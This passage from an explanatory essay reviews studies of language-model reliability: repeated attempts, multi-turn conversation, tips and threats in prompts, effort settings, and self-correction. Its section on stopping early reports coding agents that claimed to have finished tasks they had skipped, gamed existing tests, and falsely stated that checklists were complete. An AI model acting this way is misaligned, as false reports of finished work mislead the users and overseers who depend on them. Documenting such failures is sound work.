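Dalal and colleagues tested their method, Variator, on 60 hard programming problems. With one attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on a rewritten version (26.5%) than on the original (29.8%), perhaps because it had seen some of the originals in training. With 20 attempts, the rewritten versions did slightly better, at 48.0% against 47.5%. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a rewritten version in place of each original, so that the model couldn't have seen it before. Variator reached 48.2%, compared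 with 42.7% for 20 attempts at the same version.

The gain is modest, and about half of the attempts still failed even with 20 versions of a problem. But Dalal and colleagues also found that presentation affects the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. They made 30 versions of each of several problems, had experts remove any that had become easier or harder, and ran each version 50 times. Success rates differed between versions by more than chance could explain (p < 0.0005). So it is worth trying failed tasks in other versions before concluding that a model like B lacks an ability.

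### When there is only one attempt

For work such as handling refunds, where an agent gets only one attempt at each decision, pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) matters more than pass@k (the chance that at least one does). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) traces pass^k to a 2024 paper by Shunyu Yao and colleagues that introduced τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test.

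Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, five times on each of 26 tasks from τ-bench and 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA. They measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Model B would score 1 and model A 0.36.

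Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models they tested, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, so pass@k was higher than pass^k. A broader reliability score, which also covered rewording, technical faults and the models' confidence in their answers, improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The researchers set randomness to zero where the models allowed it, so the models may be even less consistent in ordinary use.

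Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, partly because consistent failure also scores highly on this measure. If an agent that always failed a task starts to solve it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, although it has become more useful. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes. By that measure, older models could be quite reliable on some questions. GPT-4o's pass^100 was about 30% in Meincke and colleagues' tests.

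Making models more capable is not enough while they still make mistakes, because an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to use safely than one that fails at random. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would also be perfectly reliable, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect.

### Losing the thread in conversation

Reliability can also fall sharply when a request is spread over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into parts. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to say when he will have 60. The split version begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and the numbers follow over several messages. Another AI model played the user.

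The team tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs for each instruction and condition. The models did 39% worse on average when the instruction came in pieces. When they got all the pieces in a single message, they reached 95% of their original score, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

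This suggests that the models mostly kept their abilities but used them less reliably, although the definition of aptitude is generous. Four of the six kinds of task have only right and wrong answers, and on those a model needs two successes in ten runs for full aptitude. If it fell from ten successes to three, its aptitude wouldn't change, and the whole loss would count as unreliability.

Reducing the randomness helped only when the model got the full instruction at once. With randomness at zero, the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst runs fell from 18 points to 3 for complete instructions, but stayed around 30 points when the instruction came in parts over a conversation. The models often proposed a full solution too early, guessed at missing details, and then relied on their own wrong answers.

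Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the problem is a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, not a lack of capability. Their method for closing that gap reduced the losses. But incomplete instructions can't explain all the losses Laban and colleagues found. When the user's last message repeated every detail, GPT-4o scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 59.1% without the reminder and 93.0% when it had the complete instruction from the start. So even with the same information, it did 16 points worse after a conversation that had gone wrong.

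The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may recover better. The simulated conversations always provided enough information by the end to solve the task, but real ones may not.

### Repeated guesses from one person

People also give different answers when asked the same question twice. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Vul and Pashler inferred that people draw each guess from a range of possible answers instead of holding one fixed estimate. This resembles how a language model produces its answers.

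In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 471 students. They scored each guess by its squared error, which makes large mistakes count for much more than small ones. The mean squared error was 589 for first guesses, 615 for second guesses and 541 for the average of the two, about 8% lower than for first guesses. Another 140 students made their second guess three weeks later, and for them the reduction was about 10%. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, waiting three weeks had clearly increased the benefit over the first guess, but Steegen and colleagues found no significant difference in that benefit between their two groups.

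Averaging can't remove an error that all the guesses share. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* describes a task in which averaging more and more guesses from one person would remove only about half the error in the first guess, while averaging guesses from many people would remove nearly all of it. Majority voting among a model's answers has a similar limit, because every run draws on the same training.

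A person making a second guess usually remembers the first, but a fresh run of a model has no access to earlier runs. Asking a model for several estimates in one reply is closer to the human case, because each estimate can depend on those before it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested this with five estimates and found that it did not consistently remove bias.

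These experiments support the defenders' point that people also benefit from a second try. But they used questions that hardly anyone can answer exactly, and measured how far off the guesses were. To compare people's reliability with a model's, researchers would have to ask people the same easy questions repeatedly, far enough apart that they forget their answers, and count how often a right answer was followed by a wrong one.

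## Telling the model to try harder

People often do better on a second try just by paying more attention. Users hope a model will do the same when they tell it to "try harder" after a mistake, but the phrase can mean four different things: encouraging the model, offering it a reward or threatening it, telling it to think for longer, or choosing a higher effort setting, which is outside the prompt.

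It isn't obvious why appeals such as offering a tip should change a model's output, since the model can't spend the money. They may make the prompt look like the start of a more careful piece of text, which the model then continues with more care. They may get the model to write out more reasoning, which lets it use more computation. Or they may change the model's estimate of how much work the user wants. Someone who asks for a summary of a report might want two lines or two pages, and "be thorough" suggests two pages.

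Imitating careful text mattered most for early models. OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 only to continue text, and most text isn't anyone's best work. One user found that GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time after a plain description of the task, and 76% of the time when the prompt looked like documentation for the programming language Python. The second prompt contained no more information about how to sort. This fits Lampinen's idea that a model's answers reflect the contexts it might be in, since examples in programming manuals are usually right. Developers have since trained models to give good answers in almost any context, so asking for care now makes less difference.

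### Encouragement, tips and threats

The best-known case for encouragement is *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), which introduced EmotionPrompt, a technique that adds a sentence such as "This is very important to my career" to the request. The paper reported a relative improvement of 115% on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

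Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, found that this figure came from picking the most successful of 11 emotional sentences. When they averaged the original study's results over all the sentences, the improvement was 4.4% on BIG-Bench and 2.6% over all the tests. The study used only 45 tasks, so luck could easily have inflated the best result.

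They then tried the technique on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with 750 questions that they had checked by hand. Each question got one of the sentences at random. Accuracy rose by about 1%, which was not significant (p = 0.74). Telling the models to act as experts did no better. Each of the five tests had 150 questions, so one model's score on one test had to change by roughly ten points to be significant. The replication therefore can't rule out a gain as small as 2.6%, but it makes a large gain very unlikely, at least for models of that time.

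Google co-founder Sergey Brin has claimed that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". To test this, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, added eight appeals to 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. They offered tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars, and threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. Five models answered every question 25 times under each condition.

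The appeals made no meaningful difference overall. Of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, 15 were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance. But 14 of those 15 were in two Gemini models, and some were drops in score. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored four points lower on the science questions when the user mentioned their career. A prompt that imitated an email threatening to shut the model down lowered the Gemini models' scores because they sometimes responded to the email instead of the question.

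The one large gain, nearly ten points, came when Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the engineering questions with a prompt describing an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment. The expert's predecessor had been killed for careless work, and the expert would earn a billion dollars for doing the work well. The prompt didn't work for the other models. It also combined a role, a threat, a reward and an instruction to finish the task fully, so nobody can tell which part helped Gemini.

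Scores on individual questions rose by up to 36 points and fell by up to 35. This resembles the effect of politeness in the same group's earlier report, but the evidence here is weaker. With 25 runs per condition instead of 100, chance differences have a standard deviation of up to 14 points, and the largest of several hundred such differences could easily reach 36.

Newer studies have similar results. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional openings usually change average accuracy only slightly, and whether it rises or falls depends on the task and the model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured manipulative behaviour rather than accuracy, but it covers the kind of sentence that companies often put in their instructions, such as "you are graded on accuracy". Incentives like this, which only restated an agent's goal, had little effect. The paper distinguishes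 them from incentives built into the scoring, such as a penalty that the agent actually receives.

### What rewards do for people

Defenders of models might reply that people also need a reason to do their best. In 2011 the psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined 46 samples from experiments in which researchers promised some people rewards for doing well on an IQ test. The rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations on average, or almost ten IQ points, and by more among people who had started below average. If that is right, an unpaid person's score can seriously understate their ability.

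Later work cast doubt on the size of the effect. Critics pointed out that the analysis included experiments by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who later admitted in court to making false statements about other research, and that his experiments had unusually large effects. In 2022 Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported three new experiments with 1,201 adults. Together the experiments suggested a gain of about 2.5 points, a quarter of the earlier estimate, but none found a significant gain on its own. The volunteers were healthy adults, so the effect could still be larger in children or in people with low scores.

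Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested much higher stakes in a 2023 study. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, including Wason's card puzzle, and offered some of them more than a month's income for a right answer. These students took about 40% longer but did only slightly better or no better.

So lack of effort is usually not why people fall for reasoning traps. A critic of language models can't assume that a well-paid person would avoid the model's mistake, and a defender can't assume that more effort would have prevented the mistake in either case. But money made the students spend longer on the problems, whereas a model receives only a sentence about money, which can lead to more work only if training has made the model write more after reading such sentences.

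### Better writing, same exam scores

Direct appeals for effort have worked much better on writing tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Every request said that the text would compete against others and that a win would pay for care at a children's hospital. Half of the requests ended with an appeal stressing the contest's importance and how well the model had to do. Three other models, which saw neither the prize nor the appeal, then compared the texts in pairs.

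The text written after the appeal won 76.8% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, where 50% would mean no effect. It won 84% for essays, about 81% for grant abstracts and incident reports, and 62% for translations. The gain was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. A weaker cue also helped. Models told they were "world-class" beat the same models told they were "skilled" 61.2% of the time.

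By contrast, promising outcomes had almost no effect. Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals. From these choices they built a ranking that predicted 94% of the model's other choices. They then promised the model that if its text won, an outcome from the top or bottom third of its ranking would happen. Texts written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Models wrote no better when a win was supposed to save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake.

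Harmful prizes made the models' writing worse, so the models didn't simply ignore the prize. When a win would fund something that developers train models to avoid, the text won only 40.5% of the time against text written for no stated cause.

The effect of the direct appeal is probably real, but the headline figure overstates it. After the appeal, essays grew by an average of 17 words and incident reports by 66, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. Some improvements remained after Zhou and Ackerman allowed for length, including deeper arguments in the essays. The translations also became more fluent, which padding can't easily explain. But another AI model graded these qualities, and no one tested whether people would prefer the same texts.

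Leaving out ties also makes the gain look bigger. In the comparison of favoured and unfavoured outcomes, 54% of the pairs tied. If as many pairs had tied in the test of the direct appeal, the appeal would have won about 35% of all comparisons, lost 11% and made no visible difference in the rest. The true share of ties in that test was probably lower, since the texts differed more.

Exams leave less room for this kind of gain than essays do. Suppose a model reliably answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, has no chance on 20, and gets the other ten right half the time. If an appeal raised its success rate on those ten from 50% to 70%, its expected score would rise by only two points, which a researcher could easily miss. Nearly every essay can be made a little better, and a judge comparing two essays side by side can notice the difference.

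A request for an essay also leaves open how long and ambitious the essay should be. An appeal helps to settle that, but it doesn't change the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Zhou and Ackerman didn't try the direct appeal on exam questions, so the contrast relies on results from Meincke and colleagues, who used older models and different appeals. Zhou and Ackerman did try promising outcomes on programming problems. The models solved 57.7% when promised a favoured outcome, 59.5% when promised an unfavoured one and 57.3% when promised nothing.

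The models could write better than they did in response to the plain request, which is a failure of reliability more than a flaw in the request. The request already included the fact that only the best text would win, and someone who enters a contest doesn't usually need a second reminder to do well. It therefore left out little that a reasonable person would have needed.

### What models report about their motivation

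If a model's effort varies, asking the model might be one way to find out. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five older models, including GPT-4o, rate their motivation for 1,305 small tasks from 0 to 100, both before and after each task. Explaining computer code got high ratings, and counting from one to a billion got low ones. The models gave similar ratings when asked again, and they tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher.

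Higher ratings also went with better work, as judged by another model. The correlation with overall performance was 0.33 for ratings given beforehand and 0.41 for those given afterwards. These correlations are moderate (0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance), and they don't show that motivation caused the better work. The type of task explained 68% of the variation in ratings, and the tasks deliberately included some that the models couldn't do, such as physical ones. A model that rates an impossible task low and then fails at it would produce the same correlation without any motivation.

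The experiments with added sentences are more informative because the tasks stayed the same. Sentences meant to motivate, such as a promise of $1,000, reliably raised the models' ratings of their own motivation but improved the work of only some models. The threat of losing money worked better than the chance of gaining it in four of the five models, and also made answers longer. Sentences meant to discourage lowered the ratings and made answers worse and shorter. So a model's reported motivation is a poor guide to whether encouragement has improved its work.

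Making models do less is easier than making them do more, perhaps because the discouraging sentences were also instructions. One included the phrase "no point in trying hard". A model that treats this as a description of what the user wants will write less, whether or not it has anything like motivation. The motivating sentences were requests for good work, which models already try to produce by default.

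### When more thinking helps

Telling models to think used to help more than encouraging them, but that benefit has largely disappeared. The sentence "Let's think step by step", which had helped GPT-3 so much with word problems, brought no overall gain when Vaugrante and colleagues tested it in 2024. It lengthened GPT-4o's average answer from 531 to 931 characters but barely changed its accuracy. By then, most models wrote out some reasoning without being told to.

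Whether an instruction helps also depends on how hard the task is. In one informal test of 40 models on multiplication, telling the models to think step by step raised accuracy by 17 to 20 points for numbers with four to seven digits. It didn't help with shorter numbers, which the models could already multiply. With eight or more digits, nearly every answer was wrong whatever the prompt.

On some tasks, thinking makes the result worse. Psychologists have found that people recognise a face less well after describing it in words, and that looking for explicit rules can make them worse at picking up a pattern. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate to find out where models might do worse too.

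One task used made-up words that followed hidden rules. After seeing 15 examples, the model had to judge whether a new word followed the same rules, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when told to think step by step. On a smaller set, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, 36.3 points below GPT-4o answering directly. The first comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning, since o1-preview and GPT-4o differ in more than how long they think. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and did slightly better with reasoning.

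Thinking also made all six vision models worse at matching faces, and it slowed the learning of categories that had exceptions to a simple rule. On the other three tasks, thinking didn't hurt the models as it hurts people. People make worse choices when they deliberate over options with many features, apparently because they can't hold them all in memory. The models had the whole list in the prompt, and their choices improved. On a task about spotting contradictions, the models did no better than chance without thinking, so thinking could only help. On a task about tilting glasses of water, where people do best by imagining the movement, thinking made little difference to the models.

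Whether "take your time" is good advice therefore depends on the task for both models and people, though not always in the same way. It also depends on how a model uses the time. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models maths exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions and a single limit on their total reasoning. The models could see how many points each question was worth and work in any order.

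The models mostly worked through the exam questions in order until the reasoning ran out. Later questions got less work, and the correlation between a question's position and the effort it received strengthened from −0.17 with five questions to −0.48 with 20. A question's point value hardly affected how much work it got. In the longest exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. Telling the models to plan their effort wisely spread the work more evenly, but they still didn't favour the questions worth the most points. A user who puts many questions in one message and asks for careful thought may get it only for the first few.

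### Effort settings

An effort setting changes the amount of reasoning more directly than a sentence in the prompt. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, tested this on 125 interactive visual puzzles, such as moving a sofa round a corner. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles. Four models tried each puzzle once at every setting:

| Model | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
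| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.2% | 83.2% |

The fourth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 29.6% and 33.6% at all settings, a difference that chance could explain with 125 puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rise of 45 points is far too large to be chance. Testing it only at the lowest setting would have badly underestimated its ability, but the choice of setting doesn't explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's low scores.

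More reasoning doesn't explain why some models are better than others, though. At the medium setting, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 319 fragments of text for reasoning per attempt and solved 74.1% of the puzzles. Kimi K3, which has no medium setting and ran at high, used about 24,000 and solved 32.0%. The stronger models tended to use relatively more reasoning on hard puzzles, while several weaker ones used almost as much on easy puzzles as on hard ones.

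Ding and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 293 failed attempts by three openly available models. The model questioned its crucial mistake at least once in 89% of these attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. In 74%, it described details that weren't on the screen. These figures cover only failures, so they can't show how often longer reasoning corrected a mistake and led to success. They do suggest that some models gain so little from extra thinking because they can misread the picture and then keep reasoning from the misreading.

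Social tasks gain less from a higher effort setting. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in small teams where a colleague caused a problem, and counted only tasks that the model could solve alone. High effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On average, the models became better at noticing what colleagues needed but worse at holding firm in a conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to a pushy teammate in 90% of runs at its default setting and 96% at high effort. Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote more at high effort but used its tools less, so it read less of the shared files and missed problems recorded there.

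### Stopping early and claiming to have finished

Asking an agent to be thorough matters most when it works for hours without supervision. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports a case described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave the coding agent Claude Code 80 files and told it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11.

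In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt described many similar experiences from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects whose results were hard to check. Opus 4.5 in particular often skipped parts of a large task and then presented the work as complete. When he asked it to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks, it added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed.

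Better instructions helped less than one would expect. Greenblatt wrote instructions that strongly urged the model to work thoroughly and not stop early, but the model often ignored them. He added a checklist to complete before finishing, and the model gave excuses such as time limits that didn't exist. He then set up the software so that the model could finish only after stating that it had completed the checklist, and sometimes that statement was false. Smaller tasks and separate reviewers eventually solved most of the problem, but made the work slower and more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent too long on the checks.

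One explanation is limited skill, since a model may lose track of a long project's many requirements or misunderstand the difficult ones. The problem was worst when Opus 4.5 had nearly filled its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, left tasks badly incomplete much less often. In the simpler setting of Fan and colleagues' exams, models similarly neglected later questions, with no sign that they were hiding it.

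Greenblatt thinks training is the main cause. Developers reward models for work that looks successful to a grader, and when the work is hard to check, an incomplete job with a confident report may be rewarded as much as a complete one. This would explain why the model often skipped parts where failure would be hard to spot, and why its reports were full of reassuring lists and tick marks. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually answered at once that it hadn't. So it could detect the omissions, though perhaps only when asked.

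The economics of training could have the same effect. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders used to favour long answers, which taught models to write more, and that developers then trained them to be concise because long answers are expensive. If developers go too far, models do less than the user asked without saying so. Something like this happened at Anthropic. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, examined nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded in April 2026 that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic later blamed several technical problems, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Users hadn't started asking for less, so their prompts can't explain the change.

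The two explanations can both be true, but they predict different results. If the model lacks the skill, it should also fail when someone gives it the skipped part as a separate task with plenty of room. If it does that part well, it has the skill, and either the length of the project or the training kept the model from using it. Developers could separate those two causes by training a model on long tasks with graders who check every part. If the model then finishes its work without getting better at the individual parts, the old rewards probably caused it to skip them.

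Greenblatt's evidence comes from one person's unusually demanding projects. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. He estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his. He expected it to last longest on work that even experts find hard to judge, where users are least likely to notice that the model stopped early.

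## Asking the model to check its own answer

Claude usually admitted that it had skipped work once Greenblatt asked about it. Teachers tell pupils to check their answers to catch mistakes. Researchers use the term intrinsic self-correction for when a model revises its answer without new information, a tool or an outside verdict on the answer. The term excludes revisions made after an error message or a hint from someone who knows the answer.

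Telling a model to "check your answer" gives it only a method to follow. The model may then correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which has happened.

### Gains and losses from a second look

A revision can have four outcomes:

| First answer | Revised answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The right answer survives |
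| Right | Wrong | Revision does harm |
| Wrong | Right | The model recovers |
| Wrong | Wrong | The error persists |

Only harm and recovery change the score. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision puts right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. If A is the model's accuracy on the first try, then A of its answers can be spoiled and 1 − A can be put right:

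change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

Suppose the recovery rate is 35% and the harm rate is 5%. If a model first gets 60 of 100 questions right, checking fixes 14 of its 40 errors and spoils 3 of its 60 right answers, so it gains 11 points. If it first gets 95 right, checking fixes an average of 1.75 of its 5 errors and spoils 4.75 right answers, so it loses 3 points. Gains and losses balance when the initial accuracy, A, equals the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is 0.35 / 0.40, or 87.5%.

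So checking that helps a mediocre model can hurt a good one. With the same recovery rate, a model that is 95% accurate would benefit only if its harm rate were below about 1.8%.

A real case comes close to this example. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had Llama-3.1-70B revise its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The model corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision breaks even when the starting accuracy is about 87%. The model started at 89.3%, so revising lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

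### Why the early results looked better

By 2023, several papers had reported that models gave better answers after criticising and rewriting their own work. Jie Huang and colleagues examined these results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and found that some of the experiments had used the answer key. The software compared each answer with the correct one and asked for a revision only if it was wrong, so revising could raise the score but never lower it. A model that gets 75% of five-option questions right would gain about six points just by guessing among the other four options whenever its answer was marked wrong.

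Without the answer key, the gains disappeared. After one round of revision, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on school word problems, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on common-sense questions. The instruction to "find problems with your answer" implied that there were some, but more neutral wordings did not produce gains either.

Huang and colleagues also found a case in which the first prompt was incomplete. The task was to write a text using a long list of given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that the text must include all of them, but the revision prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. In the original study, revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. In this case, the defenders of language models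 were right that better instructions would help, and the original study had credited self-correction with a gain that came from clearer instructions.

### Where checking works and where it doesn't

Newer models can sometimes improve their answers by revising them without an answer key. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic problems, difficult reasoning questions, expert exam questions and word games. With results pooled across models, revision raised the score on every benchmark.

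The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, where the task is to make every clause of a logical formula true. In the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", for example, making A true and C false satisfies the first clause but not the second. Finding a solution to a long formula can take a lot of searching, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the clauses. Revision removed about two-thirds of the models' errors on these problems, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

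The gains also tended to be larger on questions whose answers were easier to verify. Two other AI models rated 23 kinds of reasoning question for ease of verification, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the gains. Time arithmetic gained 12.7 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, mostly gained less than the others, partly because it had fewer errors to fix. It started at 97% on the satisfiability problems, so it could gain at most 3 points there.

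Zhang's results look much worse. Among 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school word problems, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Zhang also gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and the more forceful requests to switch led to extra changes that spoiled more answers than they fixed.

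The formula explains much of the difference between the two studies. These rates come from their counts:

| Study | Model and task | First accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | +17.9 |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | −0.5 |
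| Zhang | Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 21% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B, word problems | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 65% | +25.5 |

A satisfiability problem gives the model something definite to check, whereas with a question about a passage it can only reread the passage and form another impression. Rechecking is also unlikely to help on BoolQ because models already do well on it and, with only two possible answers, any change to a right answer makes it wrong. A model with 85% accuracy that switched a random tenth of its answers would lose seven percentage points.

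The two studies also disagree less than their headline results suggest. Some of the models Stav and colleagues tested did worse on particular tasks after revision. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on 98.7% of turns, and its score fell. Revision did not lower accuracy in most of Zhang's cases outside BoolQ.

At least one gain looked more like the result of guessing again than of finding mistakes. On the expert exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 22 of 200 questions right. After revising its answers, it got 17 of those wrong and 22 others right, which raised its score from 11% to 13.5%.

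Some of the largest gains probably came from letting the model reason at greater length. Llama-3.1-8B normally gets more than 80% of these word problems right when it writes out its working, so a first score of 17.4% suggests that something about the first prompt held it back. For the harder reasoning questions, Stav and colleagues first asked for a short answer, then had the model write a critique before answering again. They were careful not to add information about the task in the later prompts, but the model's first answers might have contained fewer mistakes if the first prompt had invited as much reasoning.

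### Finding an error and fixing one

To find an error in its answer, a model has to judge every step, including the correct ones. If someone points out a faulty step, the model no longer has to find the error or decide whether the answer needs changing. A model that checks its own work may miss a faulty step for the same reason it made the mistake.

Gladys Tyen and colleagues tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (2024). They collected about 2,000 step-by-step solutions to puzzles such as sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. People agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was, but GPT-4, the best model tested, located it only about 53% of the time. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and had it continue from there with a different step, it corrected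 many of the wrong answers. The models could often solve the puzzles, and mainly lacked a reliable way to notice their mistakes.

Models also seem to correct their own errors less often than a user's. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, the 14 models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in the user's message, a failure Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot.

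Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Since "Wait" doesn't identify the error, these models evidently could correct the errors but weren't doing so. Tsui suggests that human-written training examples rarely show someone making a mistake and then fixing it. Models trained by rewarding correct final answers, as reasoning models are, had a much smaller blind spot.

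This is some of the best evidence that a tiny change to a prompt can bring out an unused ability. But Tsui planted an error before every "Wait". A user who adds "Wait" to every answer will also add it to correct ones, and the 89.3% figure doesn't account for any harm this does to them.

### Second thoughts inside the reasoning

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" without prompting, and people often take this as a sign of insight. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million stretches of reasoning, mostly from small models they had trained. The tasks were maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. The models changed their approach midway in about 6% of cases, and accuracy was usually lower in those cases.

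For the smallest model, answers with a change of approach were right 2.6% of the time, against 16.4% for the rest. Much of that gap arises because changes were most common on the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. On maths alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. A "Wait" in the reasoning is therefore a poor reason to trust the answer, though these figures don't show that changing approach makes answers worse, since a model may change approach because it is already struggling with the problem.

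Reconsidering worked better when it was requested. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the smallest model to reconsider and think step by step, its accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 23% of its wrong answers and changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that started at 70% would have become less accurate.

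One way to limit the harm is to ask for a second attempt only when the model seems unsure. *Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 exam questions, most with ten options. The first prompt asked for only the letter of the answer. If the model gave its chosen letter a probability below 60%, or spread its probability widely over the options, a second prompt showed it the first answer, told it that it had been uncertain, and asked it to work through the question again. The model got a second prompt on 61% of the questions. It corrected 2,912 wrong answers and changed 107 right ones to wrong, raising its overall score from 60.7% to 84.0%.

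Asking again only about the uncertain answers did more to save money than to prevent harm from rechecking, because asking again about every question gave a slightly higher score, 84.4%. The first scores were also suspiciously low. The model got 14% of the history questions and 16% of the law questions right, little better than guessing, then 75% and 66% after the second attempts. It could clearly answer far more history questions than its first score showed, but most of the gain may have come from letting it reason.

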